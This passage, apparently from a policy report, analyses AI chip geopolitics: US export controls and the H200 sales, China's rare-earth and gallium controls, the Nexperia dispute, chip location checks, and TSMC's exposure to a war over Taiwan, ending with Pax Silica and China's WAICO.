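In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The rule covered memory stacks with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which included all the HBM then in production. It also applied to memory that South Korean companies made with American technology. Some experts quoted by the Congressional Research Service regard HBM as a key obstacle to Huawei's production of Ascend chips. Yet ChangXin Memory Technologies, which was leading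 China's effort to make its own HBM, could still buy American tools in September 2025 because Washington had not blacklisted it.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the rule, the United States and 18 close partners could trade advanced chips freely, most other countries faced caps on how much compute they could import, and China, Russia and North Korea would generally be refused the chips. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It preferred to sell American AI technology to friendly countries, and warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate American law.

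In April 2025 the new administration required a licence to export the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July it agreed to let them resume, and in August it approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip on condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds. Some former officials objected that Washington had previously refused to bargain over national security controls. The fee also fits poorly with the claim that each power fears the other's lead in AI, since a government that considered the H20 dangerous in Chinese hands would be unlikely to allow its sale in return for a share of the proceeds.

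Washington and Beijing traded concessions more directly over chip-design software and rare-earth magnets. In May 2025 Washington began requiring licences for sales of the software to China, and it lifted the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing magnet exports. Both governments had used what Farrell and Newman call a chokepoint.

### The H200 and rented compute

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the TPP of the H20. The formal rule, issued in January 2026, allowed case-by-case approval for chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the original limit. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers. The chips also had to be tested in the United States, where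 they faced a 25% tariff.

Sales began slowly, and in July an American official still called them "minimal". In the quarter to 25 October, sales of all licensed chips of the H200's generation reached $2.4 billion, or about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the waiting chips had nearly 60% of the computing capacity of OpenAI's site in Abilene.

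CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that Nvidia said on 17 November it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive a week earlier after several of his relationships were disclosed. One was an alleged affair with a woman whom the US government is investigating over possible help to Chinese intelligence and chip smugglers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. Beijing denies trying to spy on him. China had largely refused to accept H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise said in remarks carried by The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

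A day before Nvidia's announcement, the Commerce Department had introduced a rule restricting rented compute. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP, so even that unusually economical project would have exceeded the limit.

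The rule covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A data-centre owner in Malaysia who bought chips for local customers would need permission before renting a large share of them to a Chinese developer. Data centres that already had such customers received 90 days to obtain a licence, so the full effect will not be visible before February 2027. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, runs many such systems.

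Most companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences to import advanced chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that the same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing system that Washington had abandoned in 2025. The new requirements restored part of that system eighteen months later.

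The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, the United States gives up little income by cutting China off while chips are scarce. In that case, its willingness to do so is weaker evidence of fear than it would be if chips were plentiful.

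### China's minerals and its orders to buyers

China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced the memory rule, China banned sales of both metals to the United States, together with antimony and very hard industrial materials. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths.

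Gallium goes mainly into radio and power chips and germanium into optical fibre and infrared equipment, so a shortage of either would hurt data-centre suppliers and arms makers sooner than it would stop accelerator production. The rules China announced in October 2025 targeted AI more directly. They covered five more rare earths and, for the first time, products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American tools. Officials were to review each sale for use in making leading-edge chips. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea later that month, and in November China suspended the October rules for a year, before those on foreign-made products had taken effect.

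On 9 November 2026, as that year ran out, China extended its suspension of the rules by two months, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. On 24 November it also extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told Voice of America that the restrictions were on hold but had not ended (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for high-performance magnets, are among the elements that remain under licence, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

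| Chinese control | Started or announced | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and for foreign products containing Chinese ones | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

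The American rule on rented compute came between the two extensions. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. A week later, the ministry left the gallium ban suspended, which is evidence against a simple spiral in which every restriction brings another. But Beijing may only have been waiting, since the two-month terms let it keep threatening to reinstate the ban during trade talks, and the wider truce also expires on 10 January.

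China's orders to its own buyers have been more consistent. After Washington allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip, and in September they effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed. China then refused to admit most of the H200s.

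These orders seem inconsistent with a condition China set in 2020, when its regulators approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox but required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips. The Congressional Research Service interprets the later pressure on Nvidia as a way to extract better chips and technical secrets. A desire to protect Huawei's sales would explain the refusals equally well, and would explain them better after the much stronger H200 became available and Beijing still refused most of them.

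### Nexperia, one company in two blocs

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips that cars use by the hundred. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, has owned it since 2019. Before the dispute, Nexperia made most of its wafers, the silicon discs that hold unfinished chips, in Germany and Britain. It sent about 70% of its European output to China, mostly to a plant in Dongguan, for cutting and packaging.

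The United States blacklisted Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 it extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions, because it feared that Wingtech was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had also founded Wingtech. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting.

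Neither half of the company could supply its usual customers. The European factories had wafers but too little packaging capacity, and the Dongguan plant could package chips but not export them. In late October the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the plant had not paid for them. The chips typically cost a few cents each, but a car cannot leave the factory without them. Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico, and other carmakers warned that they might run out.

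China began exempting civilian shipments in November after the truce with Washington, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but the company remained divided. Its Chinese arm told staff to ignore instructions from Nijmegen and looked for local wafers, while the Dutch side looked for packaging outside China. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation of the company and kept Zhang suspended.

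Nexperia's chips are used mainly by carmakers and do not train AI models, but AI accelerators also cross several borders during production. Each government involved in the Nexperia dispute had a reason for its actions. The Dutch government acted to keep production in Europe, but as a result European factories had fewer usable chips for several weeks. The shortage began within weeks, far sooner than either half of the company could build what it lacked.

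### Location checks and suspected backdoors

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 to curb smuggling, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 200 km, because the signal has to go there and back. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a smuggler could only lengthen that time.

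This would reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia had moved to China, unless someone had extracted the chip's secret key. Because it would not identify who was using a chip that stayed in Malaysia, it would not address rented compute.

To Chinese officials, a chip that reports its location to an American company looks like a tool for spying, and possibly for sabotage. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in China again, China's internet regulator cited American proposals for tracking chips and summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, which are hidden ways to enter or control a chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or "kill switches", which would let someone disable them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building one in would be a gift to hackers.

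The regulator published no evidence for its suspicion, and no public evidence contradicts Nvidia. The suspicion was still not absurd, given Stuxnet and the altered chips that Weiss said had reached the Soviet military. A location check does much less than a kill switch, but a buyer has to trust the maker that the hidden software does nothing more. Nvidia added to the confusion in December 2025 when it confirmed that it was developing optional software that could show customers where their chips were.

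The backdoor accusation also suited the Chinese government, which wanted companies to buy Huawei's chips. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the accusation was motivated by fear. Whatever the motive, the effect resembles the distrust that Weiss hoped to create in Moscow. Such distrust also weakens the leverage Washington would gain if Chinese developers continued to depend on Nvidia.

### How short of compute Chinese developers are

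In early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of known AI supercomputers and China had about 15%, according to a count by Epoch AI. The count covered only a small part of the world's AI compute, and Chinese owners had become more secretive, so the real gap may be smaller.

China cannot yet make enough AI chips to meet its own demand. Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, far fewer than customers wanted, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report from November in Hindustan Times. The report puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. Part of the problem is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its Ascend chips had risen from about 20% to nearly 40% in a year. A wafer with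 room for 60 such chips gives 24 working ones at a 40% yield and 36 at 60%. TSMC in Taiwan made some earlier Ascend chips, which Huawei got through other design firms.

Chinese developers have made up part of the shortage with foreign hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. By late 2026 several large Chinese data centres contained smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government has never allowed Nvidia to sell there. Industry insiders told the Journal that these sites fell far short of meeting demand.

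Renting chips remotely may matter more. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Assuming that Chinese compute doubles every year, losing a quarter of it would set the country back five months, and losing a third would set it back seven. The actual loss should be smaller because some developers are already looking to use data centres in the United States and Europe through companies with no obvious link to China, though insiders doubt that they can find enough chips in one place to train a new model.

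The developers' behaviour suggests a real shortage of compute. Moonshot, a Beijing startup, suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and in October it apologised for limiting use of the next version. In mid-November DeepSeek began restricting the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free more of its chips for training. Engineers at both companies and at Alibaba said that research had repeatedly slowed in the past year, partly for lack of compute. A popular new model can overwhelm a company in any country, so Moonshot's restrictions alone are weak evidence of a national shortage. The engineers' statements are better evidence because they concern research, though the engineers gave no figure for the time lost.

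China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. China can be ten years behind in chips but only seven months behind in models because its developers use foreign chips, find ways to need fewer chips, and learn from their rivals' models and papers. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies trained their latest models on Blackwell chips. His claim rests on his own research, which he posted on social media, but it fits the reports of chip smuggling and renting. If he is right, the seven-month gap reflects the effect of controls with large holes in them, and is weak evidence of what Chinese developers could do with Chinese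 chips alone.

### Slower now, self-sufficient sooner

McGuire (2025), who had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, told Congress that controls on chips and chipmaking tools were among the most powerful instruments the United States had in its competition with China. Huang, who ran Nvidia and had a great deal of revenue at stake, disagreed. He argued that China should stay dependent on American technology, because cutting it off would only build up competitors whom Washington could not control.

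Both effects can occur, at different times. Suppose a country makes one unit of AI chips a year and imports three. With free trade, its own output grows by 50% a year. Under an embargo it loses the imports, but its factories gain every customer and double their output each year.

| Year | New chips with free trade | New chips under embargo | Total so far with free trade | Total so far under embargo |
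|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 4 | 13.8 | 7 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 8 | 20.1 | 15 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 16 | 28.2 | 31 |

With these invented numbers, the embargo holds the country back for about four years before it backfires. If AI's decisive advances came within that time, as Hendrycks and Khoja think possible, the embargo would have succeeded, but in a longer contest it would have helped the rival.

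The result depends heavily on whether output can double every year, which controls on chipmaking tools are meant to prevent. If the controls held growth to 50% a year, the embargoed country in the example would never catch up. So far the tool controls have been partial. The Congressional Research Service reports that direct American exports of chipmaking tools to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024. These figures exclude sales through other countries. Many Chinese factories could still buy tools because Washington restricted only named companies and particular levels of technology, and some of the named companies avoided the restrictions by restructuring.

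China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the American controls. In 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, China adopted a plan to lead in every part of the chip industry by 2030. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, says Beijing had already decided to build or steal the technology. The controls instead changed the behaviour of Chinese companies, which had mostly preferred Nvidia. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China thinks tighter rules could make them take domestic chips more seriously, but she does not expect quick results.

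When Washington relaxed its controls to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, several large Chinese internet companies bought about 10,000 each, but Beijing kept most of the rest out. This suggests that American controls were not the main thing pushing China towards its own chips. Repealing them would therefore no longer restore the old trade. Nor can Washington count on keeping China dependent by selling it chips, which was the main argument for allowing the H200 sales.

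DeepSeek is now training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, people familiar with the work told the Journal. They said success would show that Chinese chips can train a leading model at full scale. Success would also be the strongest evidence so far that controls hasten China's self-sufficiency. It would not relieve the shortage, because Huawei would still have to make enough chips for everyone else.

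## Taiwan's chip factories in a war

TSMC makes most of the world's AI accelerators in Taiwan, an island that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's new compute at once, whereas the drone strikes in the Gulf and Russia put individual data centres out of service.

### What other countries could replace

Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Its share is lower under broader definitions. Tom's Hardware puts Taiwan at 69% and South Korea at 31% in 2022 for all logic chips made with processes below 10 nanometres (nm). The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of the manufacturing process, and newer generations have smaller figures. Taiwan's share of AI accelerators is probably also close to 90%, since TSMC manufactures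 them for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. The main accelerators made elsewhere are Huawei's and some that TSMC makes in Arizona.

TSMC is expanding abroad, but 13 of its nearly 20 plants in development are in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). The table combines dates from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*.

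| TSMC plant | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Existing plants in Taiwan | 2 nm | Since late 2025 |
| Arizona, first plant | 4 nm | Under way |
| Tainan, Taiwan, two new plants | 3 nm | First half of 2027 and first half of 2028 |
| Arizona, second plant | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Japan, second plant | 3 nm | 2028 |
| Texas, proposed | 2 nm or newer | 2031 |

Focus Taiwan reports that the second Arizona plant will use the 2 nm process, but it would still start almost two years after Taiwan. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that TSMC will begin moving equipment into a third Arizona plant in September 2027. If that plant takes as long to fit out as the second, it could start production in mid-2028. TSMC has not committed to building a plant in Texas, and by 2031 one there would be at least one generation behind Taiwan.

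The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. Taiwan has called a slightly different target, moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States, "impossible". TSMC now plans to spend $265 billion on 12 American plants, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

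Taiwan's chip factories would take a long time to replace because of their scale. Zeng (2026), of the market research firm IDC, puts TSMC's target for 3 nm chips alone at 165,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware estimates that 2 nm capacity of 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. At that price, matching TSMC's 3 nm target would cost at least $200 billion. Accelerators also need advanced packaging to connect them to their memory, and TSMC does most of that in Taiwan too.

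Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives to TSMC. Both brought 2 nm chips to market in early 2026, before TSMC's first 2 nm chip was due to appear in a product, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). That doesn't show they could make such chips in TSMC's quantities.

### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan believe that the chip factories protect the island, an idea known as the "silicon shield". They think China would hesitate to attack because its own industry needs Taiwan's chips, and that the United States would come to Taiwan's aid because American industry needs them even more.

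The long peace is poor evidence for the theory that Taiwan's chip factories protect it. China also did not invade in the decades before TSMC opened in 1987, and President Truman sent the US Navy into the Taiwan Strait in 1950, when Taiwan had no chip factories. American support clearly has other causes, although the factories may have strengthened it. China's leaders may also care less about the economic cost than the theory assumes. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing* suggests that a leader seeking glory or a legacy might not follow business logic.

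The factories could give China a reason to attack. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, argues that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to put TSMC out of action. Missiles could do this without an invasion. This applies the reasoning behind MAIM to the factories that supply the data centres. The argument depends on China fearing American AI more than war, and the evidence that it does is weak so far.

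### The Broken Nest proposal

In *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris proposed turning the silicon shield into an explicit threat. They think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. McKinney and Harris argue that an American threat to fight is therefore losing credibility, and that carrying it out could lead to nuclear war. They would rather convince Beijing that it could take the island and still end up worse off.

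McKinney and Harris propose that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invades. To make the threat believable, they suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the factories once Taiwan had confirmed an invasion. The United States and its allies would prepare to evacuate Taiwan's chip engineers and give them refuge, and would stop selling chips to China. They cite Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron-ore mines to deter Nazi Germany.

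They would combine these threats with a clear assurance from Washington that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that China would lose less by waiting. They admit that no single punishment in their plan would be enough to deter an invasion, and that China might invade whatever the consequences.

Once an invasion had begun, Taiwan would gain little by destroying its most valuable industry, so China might not expect it to carry out the threat. An automatic mechanism would make the threat more credible, but it could also go off by mistake. If the chance of that were, for illustration, 1% a year, the chance over twenty years would be about 18%.

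American export controls have also made the threat less of a deterrent to China since 2021. McKinney and Harris pointed out that only 6% of the chips China used in 2020 came from Chinese factories. Washington has since barred TSMC from making the most powerful AI chips for Chinese customers, so losing TSMC's factories would no longer deprive China of those chips. China would still be badly hurt, because it buys many other chips from Taiwan.

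### Replies from Taiwan and the United States

In October 2022, Bloomberg reported that the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its factories in the worst case. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, denied that any such plan was being prepared, according to Taiwan News. Tom's Hardware reported that he also considered destroying the factories unnecessary, because TSMC could not produce high-end chips without foreign equipment and materials.

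The argument resumed in May 2023, when the American congressman Seth Moulton said at a conference that the United States could warn China it would "blow up TSMC" after an invasion. Michèle Flournoy, a former American official, objected immediately. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then Taiwan's defence minister, said the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility. Taiwan News reported both replies. Liberty Times reported that the full video shows Moulton offering the idea as an example, not necessarily as the best strategy.

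The Taiwanese commentator Hioe (2023) writes that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war and that Taiwan would resist it. McKinney and Harris avoid this objection by leaving the decision to Taiwan, but their plan then depends on a government that has publicly rejected it.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying the factories would hurt Taiwan's defence, because its missiles need advanced chips, and that a chip embargo on China would work better. The point about missiles matters mainly in a long war, since a leading-edge chip takes about three months to make. A clearer advantage of the embargo is that governments can offer to lift it in return for a Chinese withdrawal, whereas nobody can offer to restore a demolished factory.

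### Could the makers switch the machines off?

In May 2024, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* reported that the two companies had ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines. According to unnamed sources in the full story, which TechCentral also carried, ASML could remotely shut down its extreme ultraviolet machines and had reassured Dutch officials about this.

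Neither company has confirmed the report. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment to Bloomberg. ASML also declined to discuss a "kill switch" with The Register and confirmed only that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable", but he did not mention remote control.

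In 2026, after American officials suspected that one of its machines had reached China, ASML said it could automatically detect any interruption or lost connection among the 314 machines in use, according to Jacobs in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. It also says that customers cannot move a machine without its help. These statements make a remote shutdown more plausible, but the ability to monitor a machine does not prove that ASML can stop it. ASML also had a reason to stress its control, because it was defending itself against the American suspicion.

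### Why the factories would stop anyway

An invader who captured the factories intact probably could not run them for long. Bloomberg's sources said that extreme ultraviolet machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a machine is of limited use without ASML's suppliers and maintenance skills. Other tools also need foreign parts, software updates and engineering support. Liu argued that TSMC's factories would fail without constant contact with the outside world.

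The factories also need extremely pure chemicals, gases and light-sensitive coatings, many of them from Japan, Europe and the United States. They need uninterrupted electricity too, and Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. It can store less than two weeks' supply of liquefied natural gas, the main fuel for its power stations. A blockade could therefore stop production without any attack on the factories.

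Shortages of one or two materials are easier to manage than a blockade. Epoch AI expected even a long war in Iran to have little effect on the growth of AI compute, despite the loss of Gulf exports that chipmakers use, unless the fighting escalated dramatically. During a blockade of Taiwan, TSMC could not switch suppliers because other suppliers' ships could not reach it either. China can also restrict some supplies in peacetime, and Observer reports that TSMC has therefore begun looking for equipment with fewer rare-earth components.

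If Chen is right that an invader could not use the factories, destroying them would do little to keep advanced chips from China during the war. It would matter more afterwards, because rebuilding them would take years, while undamaged factories might reopen once suppliers and engineers returned. The chance of reopening them would give both sides something to gain from a settlement.

### Estimates of the cost

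A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would reduce China's GDP by 11% and America's by 6.6% in the first year, according to a Bloomberg Economics estimate in Insurance Journal (2026). The estimate assumes that the world loses most of its access to advanced logic chips, that trade between the two powers and their closest partners collapses, and that shipping near Taiwan stops. It also accounts for a crash in financial markets, where investors have bet heavily on AI.

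The Institute for Economics and Peace, which publishes its work on Vision of Humanity, estimates that the world would lose $10 trillion in a full-scale conflict and $2.7 trillion in a blockade. FTV News (2023) attributes to Moulton an estimate of $2 trillion for the loss of TSMC. That is about what the United States alone would lose in Bloomberg's war scenario, so most of the damage in the larger estimates must come from causes other than the loss of TSMC. These estimates give only a sense of scale, because no modern war has closed off so much trade at once and small changes in the assumptions could move them by trillions of dollars.

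Bloomberg estimates that China would lose a larger share of its economy than the United States would in a war over Taiwan. That is a strong reason for restraint, and most of that loss has nothing to do with AI chips.

### Two years without Taiwanese chips

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 customers had bought AI accelerators equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, and that about 16 million of these were running. The total has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, which implies sales of about 14 million H100 equivalents in 2025.

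Suppose Taiwan produces 90% of new capacity, a war stops all of that production at the end of 2025, and factories elsewhere continue as before. The table shows total capacity in millions of H100 equivalents, without subtracting chips that wear out.

| Case | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues, no war | 20 | 66 | 218 |
| Growth continues, no Taiwanese chips | 20 | 25 | 40 |
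| Sales stay at 14 million a year, no war | 20 | 34 | 48 |
| Sales stay level, no Taiwanese chips | 20 | 21 | 23 |

After two years of war, the world would have as much compute as it would have had after seven months of peace, assuming growth would otherwise have continued. AI developers would not notice the whole effect immediately, because owners could still install the 4 million H100 equivalents they had bought but not yet switched on, which would raise working capacity by a quarter.

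The estimate that 10% survives may be too high for the first year, because some chips made elsewhere need packaging in Taiwan. It may be too low for the second year, because Samsung and Intel could switch factories from phone and computer chips to accelerators once customers had adapted their designs.

Losing the factories would have a longer-lasting effect than losing data centres. In the earlier example of a country whose compute doubles every year, the country still has 3.1 times its original compute two years after an attack destroys 90% of its chips. If it keeps its chips but loses 90% of new supplies, it has only 1.3 times as much after two years.

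China would probably lose less of its own chip production than its rivals would of theirs. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that everyone would lose access to Taiwanese output, but Chinese factories would suffer less disruption. In the table's first year, the AI chips Huawei plans to produce in 2026 would make up less than 2% of new capacity without a war and about a sixth if Taiwan's production were lost, even if each chip equalled an H100. China would have a larger share of world production but no more compute, and its developers would lose many of the foreign chips they now buy, smuggle or rent.

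### Does moving production abroad make war more likely?

Moulton argues that war would become more likely if the United States stopped depending on Taiwan's chips, because China would conclude that the United States would not bother to defend the island. Some Taiwanese seem to share this concern, since Taiwan has debated limits on how advanced TSMC's foreign factories can be. But such limits would also protect Taiwanese jobs and know-how, so the debate is not proof that people expect the United States to defend Taiwan because of its chip factories.

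The Stimson Center expects the Arizona plants to have little effect on Taiwan's strategic advantages, because demand for chips is growing and Taiwan will make most of the advanced ones for the foreseeable future. If this is right, Moulton's fear is premature.

Moving chip production out of Taiwan could also make war less likely. If China might attack the factories to hold back American AI, as Stratechery suggests, then each plant in Arizona or Japan reduces what an attack could achieve. Mazarr makes a similar argument for dispersing data centres. Dispersing chip production would also limit the harm a war did to the rest of the world.

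Moulton's argument is stronger if China mainly wants to rule Taiwan, because American willingness to fight is then the main deterrent. But that willingness predates the chip industry, so moving some factories is unlikely to end it. The years before the new plants open could be more dangerous, because China could still deprive the United States of most of its advanced chips and would know that this opportunity was shrinking. But the United States would also have its strongest economic reason to defend Taiwan during those years.

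## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

New factories in Arizona or Japan can replace only part of what Taiwan makes, and no country can provide every part of the AI supply chain alone. The United States and China are therefore both recruiting partners. The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition it launched in December 2025 to build AI supply chains that rely less on China. China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it founded in July 2026. WAICO promises developing countries training and a voice in AI governance.

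### What Pax Silica's members signed

The founding declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints in full, does not name China. The signers want to reduce "coercive dependencies", coordinate how they protect sensitive technology, and use only networks and data centres that no country "of concern" controls. The declaration uses verbs such as "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and sets no budget, deadlines or penalties. A member that kept buying Chinese equipment would break no legal obligation.

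Accounts differ on who first signed Pax Silica. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists seven founders. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine, including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* counts eleven. ITIF's list is probably right, because the Netherlands and the UAE attended the launch but joined later.

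| Date | Joined |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE |
| February 2026 | India |
| By the end of June 2026 | European Union, Germany, Netherlands, Finland, Norway, Kazakhstan, Philippines, Costa Rica and others |

By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. He reports complaints that the group is non-binding, lacks focus, and doesn't include Canada or Mexico.

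A separate AI Opportunity Statement, issued in June, has 35 signatories. They favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). They also agreed to explore exporting AI technology together and to widen access to compute, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports.

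Some of the money associated with Pax Silica was committed before the coalition existed. A commentary in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan describes a minerals consortium with $1.8 billion in initial pledges, including $600 million from an Abu Dhabi state fund. The partners, among them the US government's development bank, announced the consortium in October 2025. The plan for the UAE's AI campus also predates the coalition. Membership may still affect companies. In February, G42, which leads the campus project, proposed a system for assuring partners that it meets Pax Silica's security demands.

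On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They defined the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure they want to protect, and proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. Washington now calls the subject "super intelligence", which some participants take to mean artificial intelligence, according to a footnote. The EU did not sign, but this need not mean that it refused, since the signers were the first ten members and met at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat".

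They want to protect infrastructure including ports, energy and communications, but they did not promise to defend one another's sites. Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the UAE after the UAE had joined Pax Silica, and neither declaration would oblige any member to help if it happened again.

### What China's organisation offers

On 16 July, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding treaty in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will follow the purposes of the UN Charter. Its main functions include bringing technical standards closer together, making AI systems work together and encouraging open-source development, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. The Kazakh news site Zakon.kz reports that WAICO's work on shared rules and standards covers only civilian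 AI.

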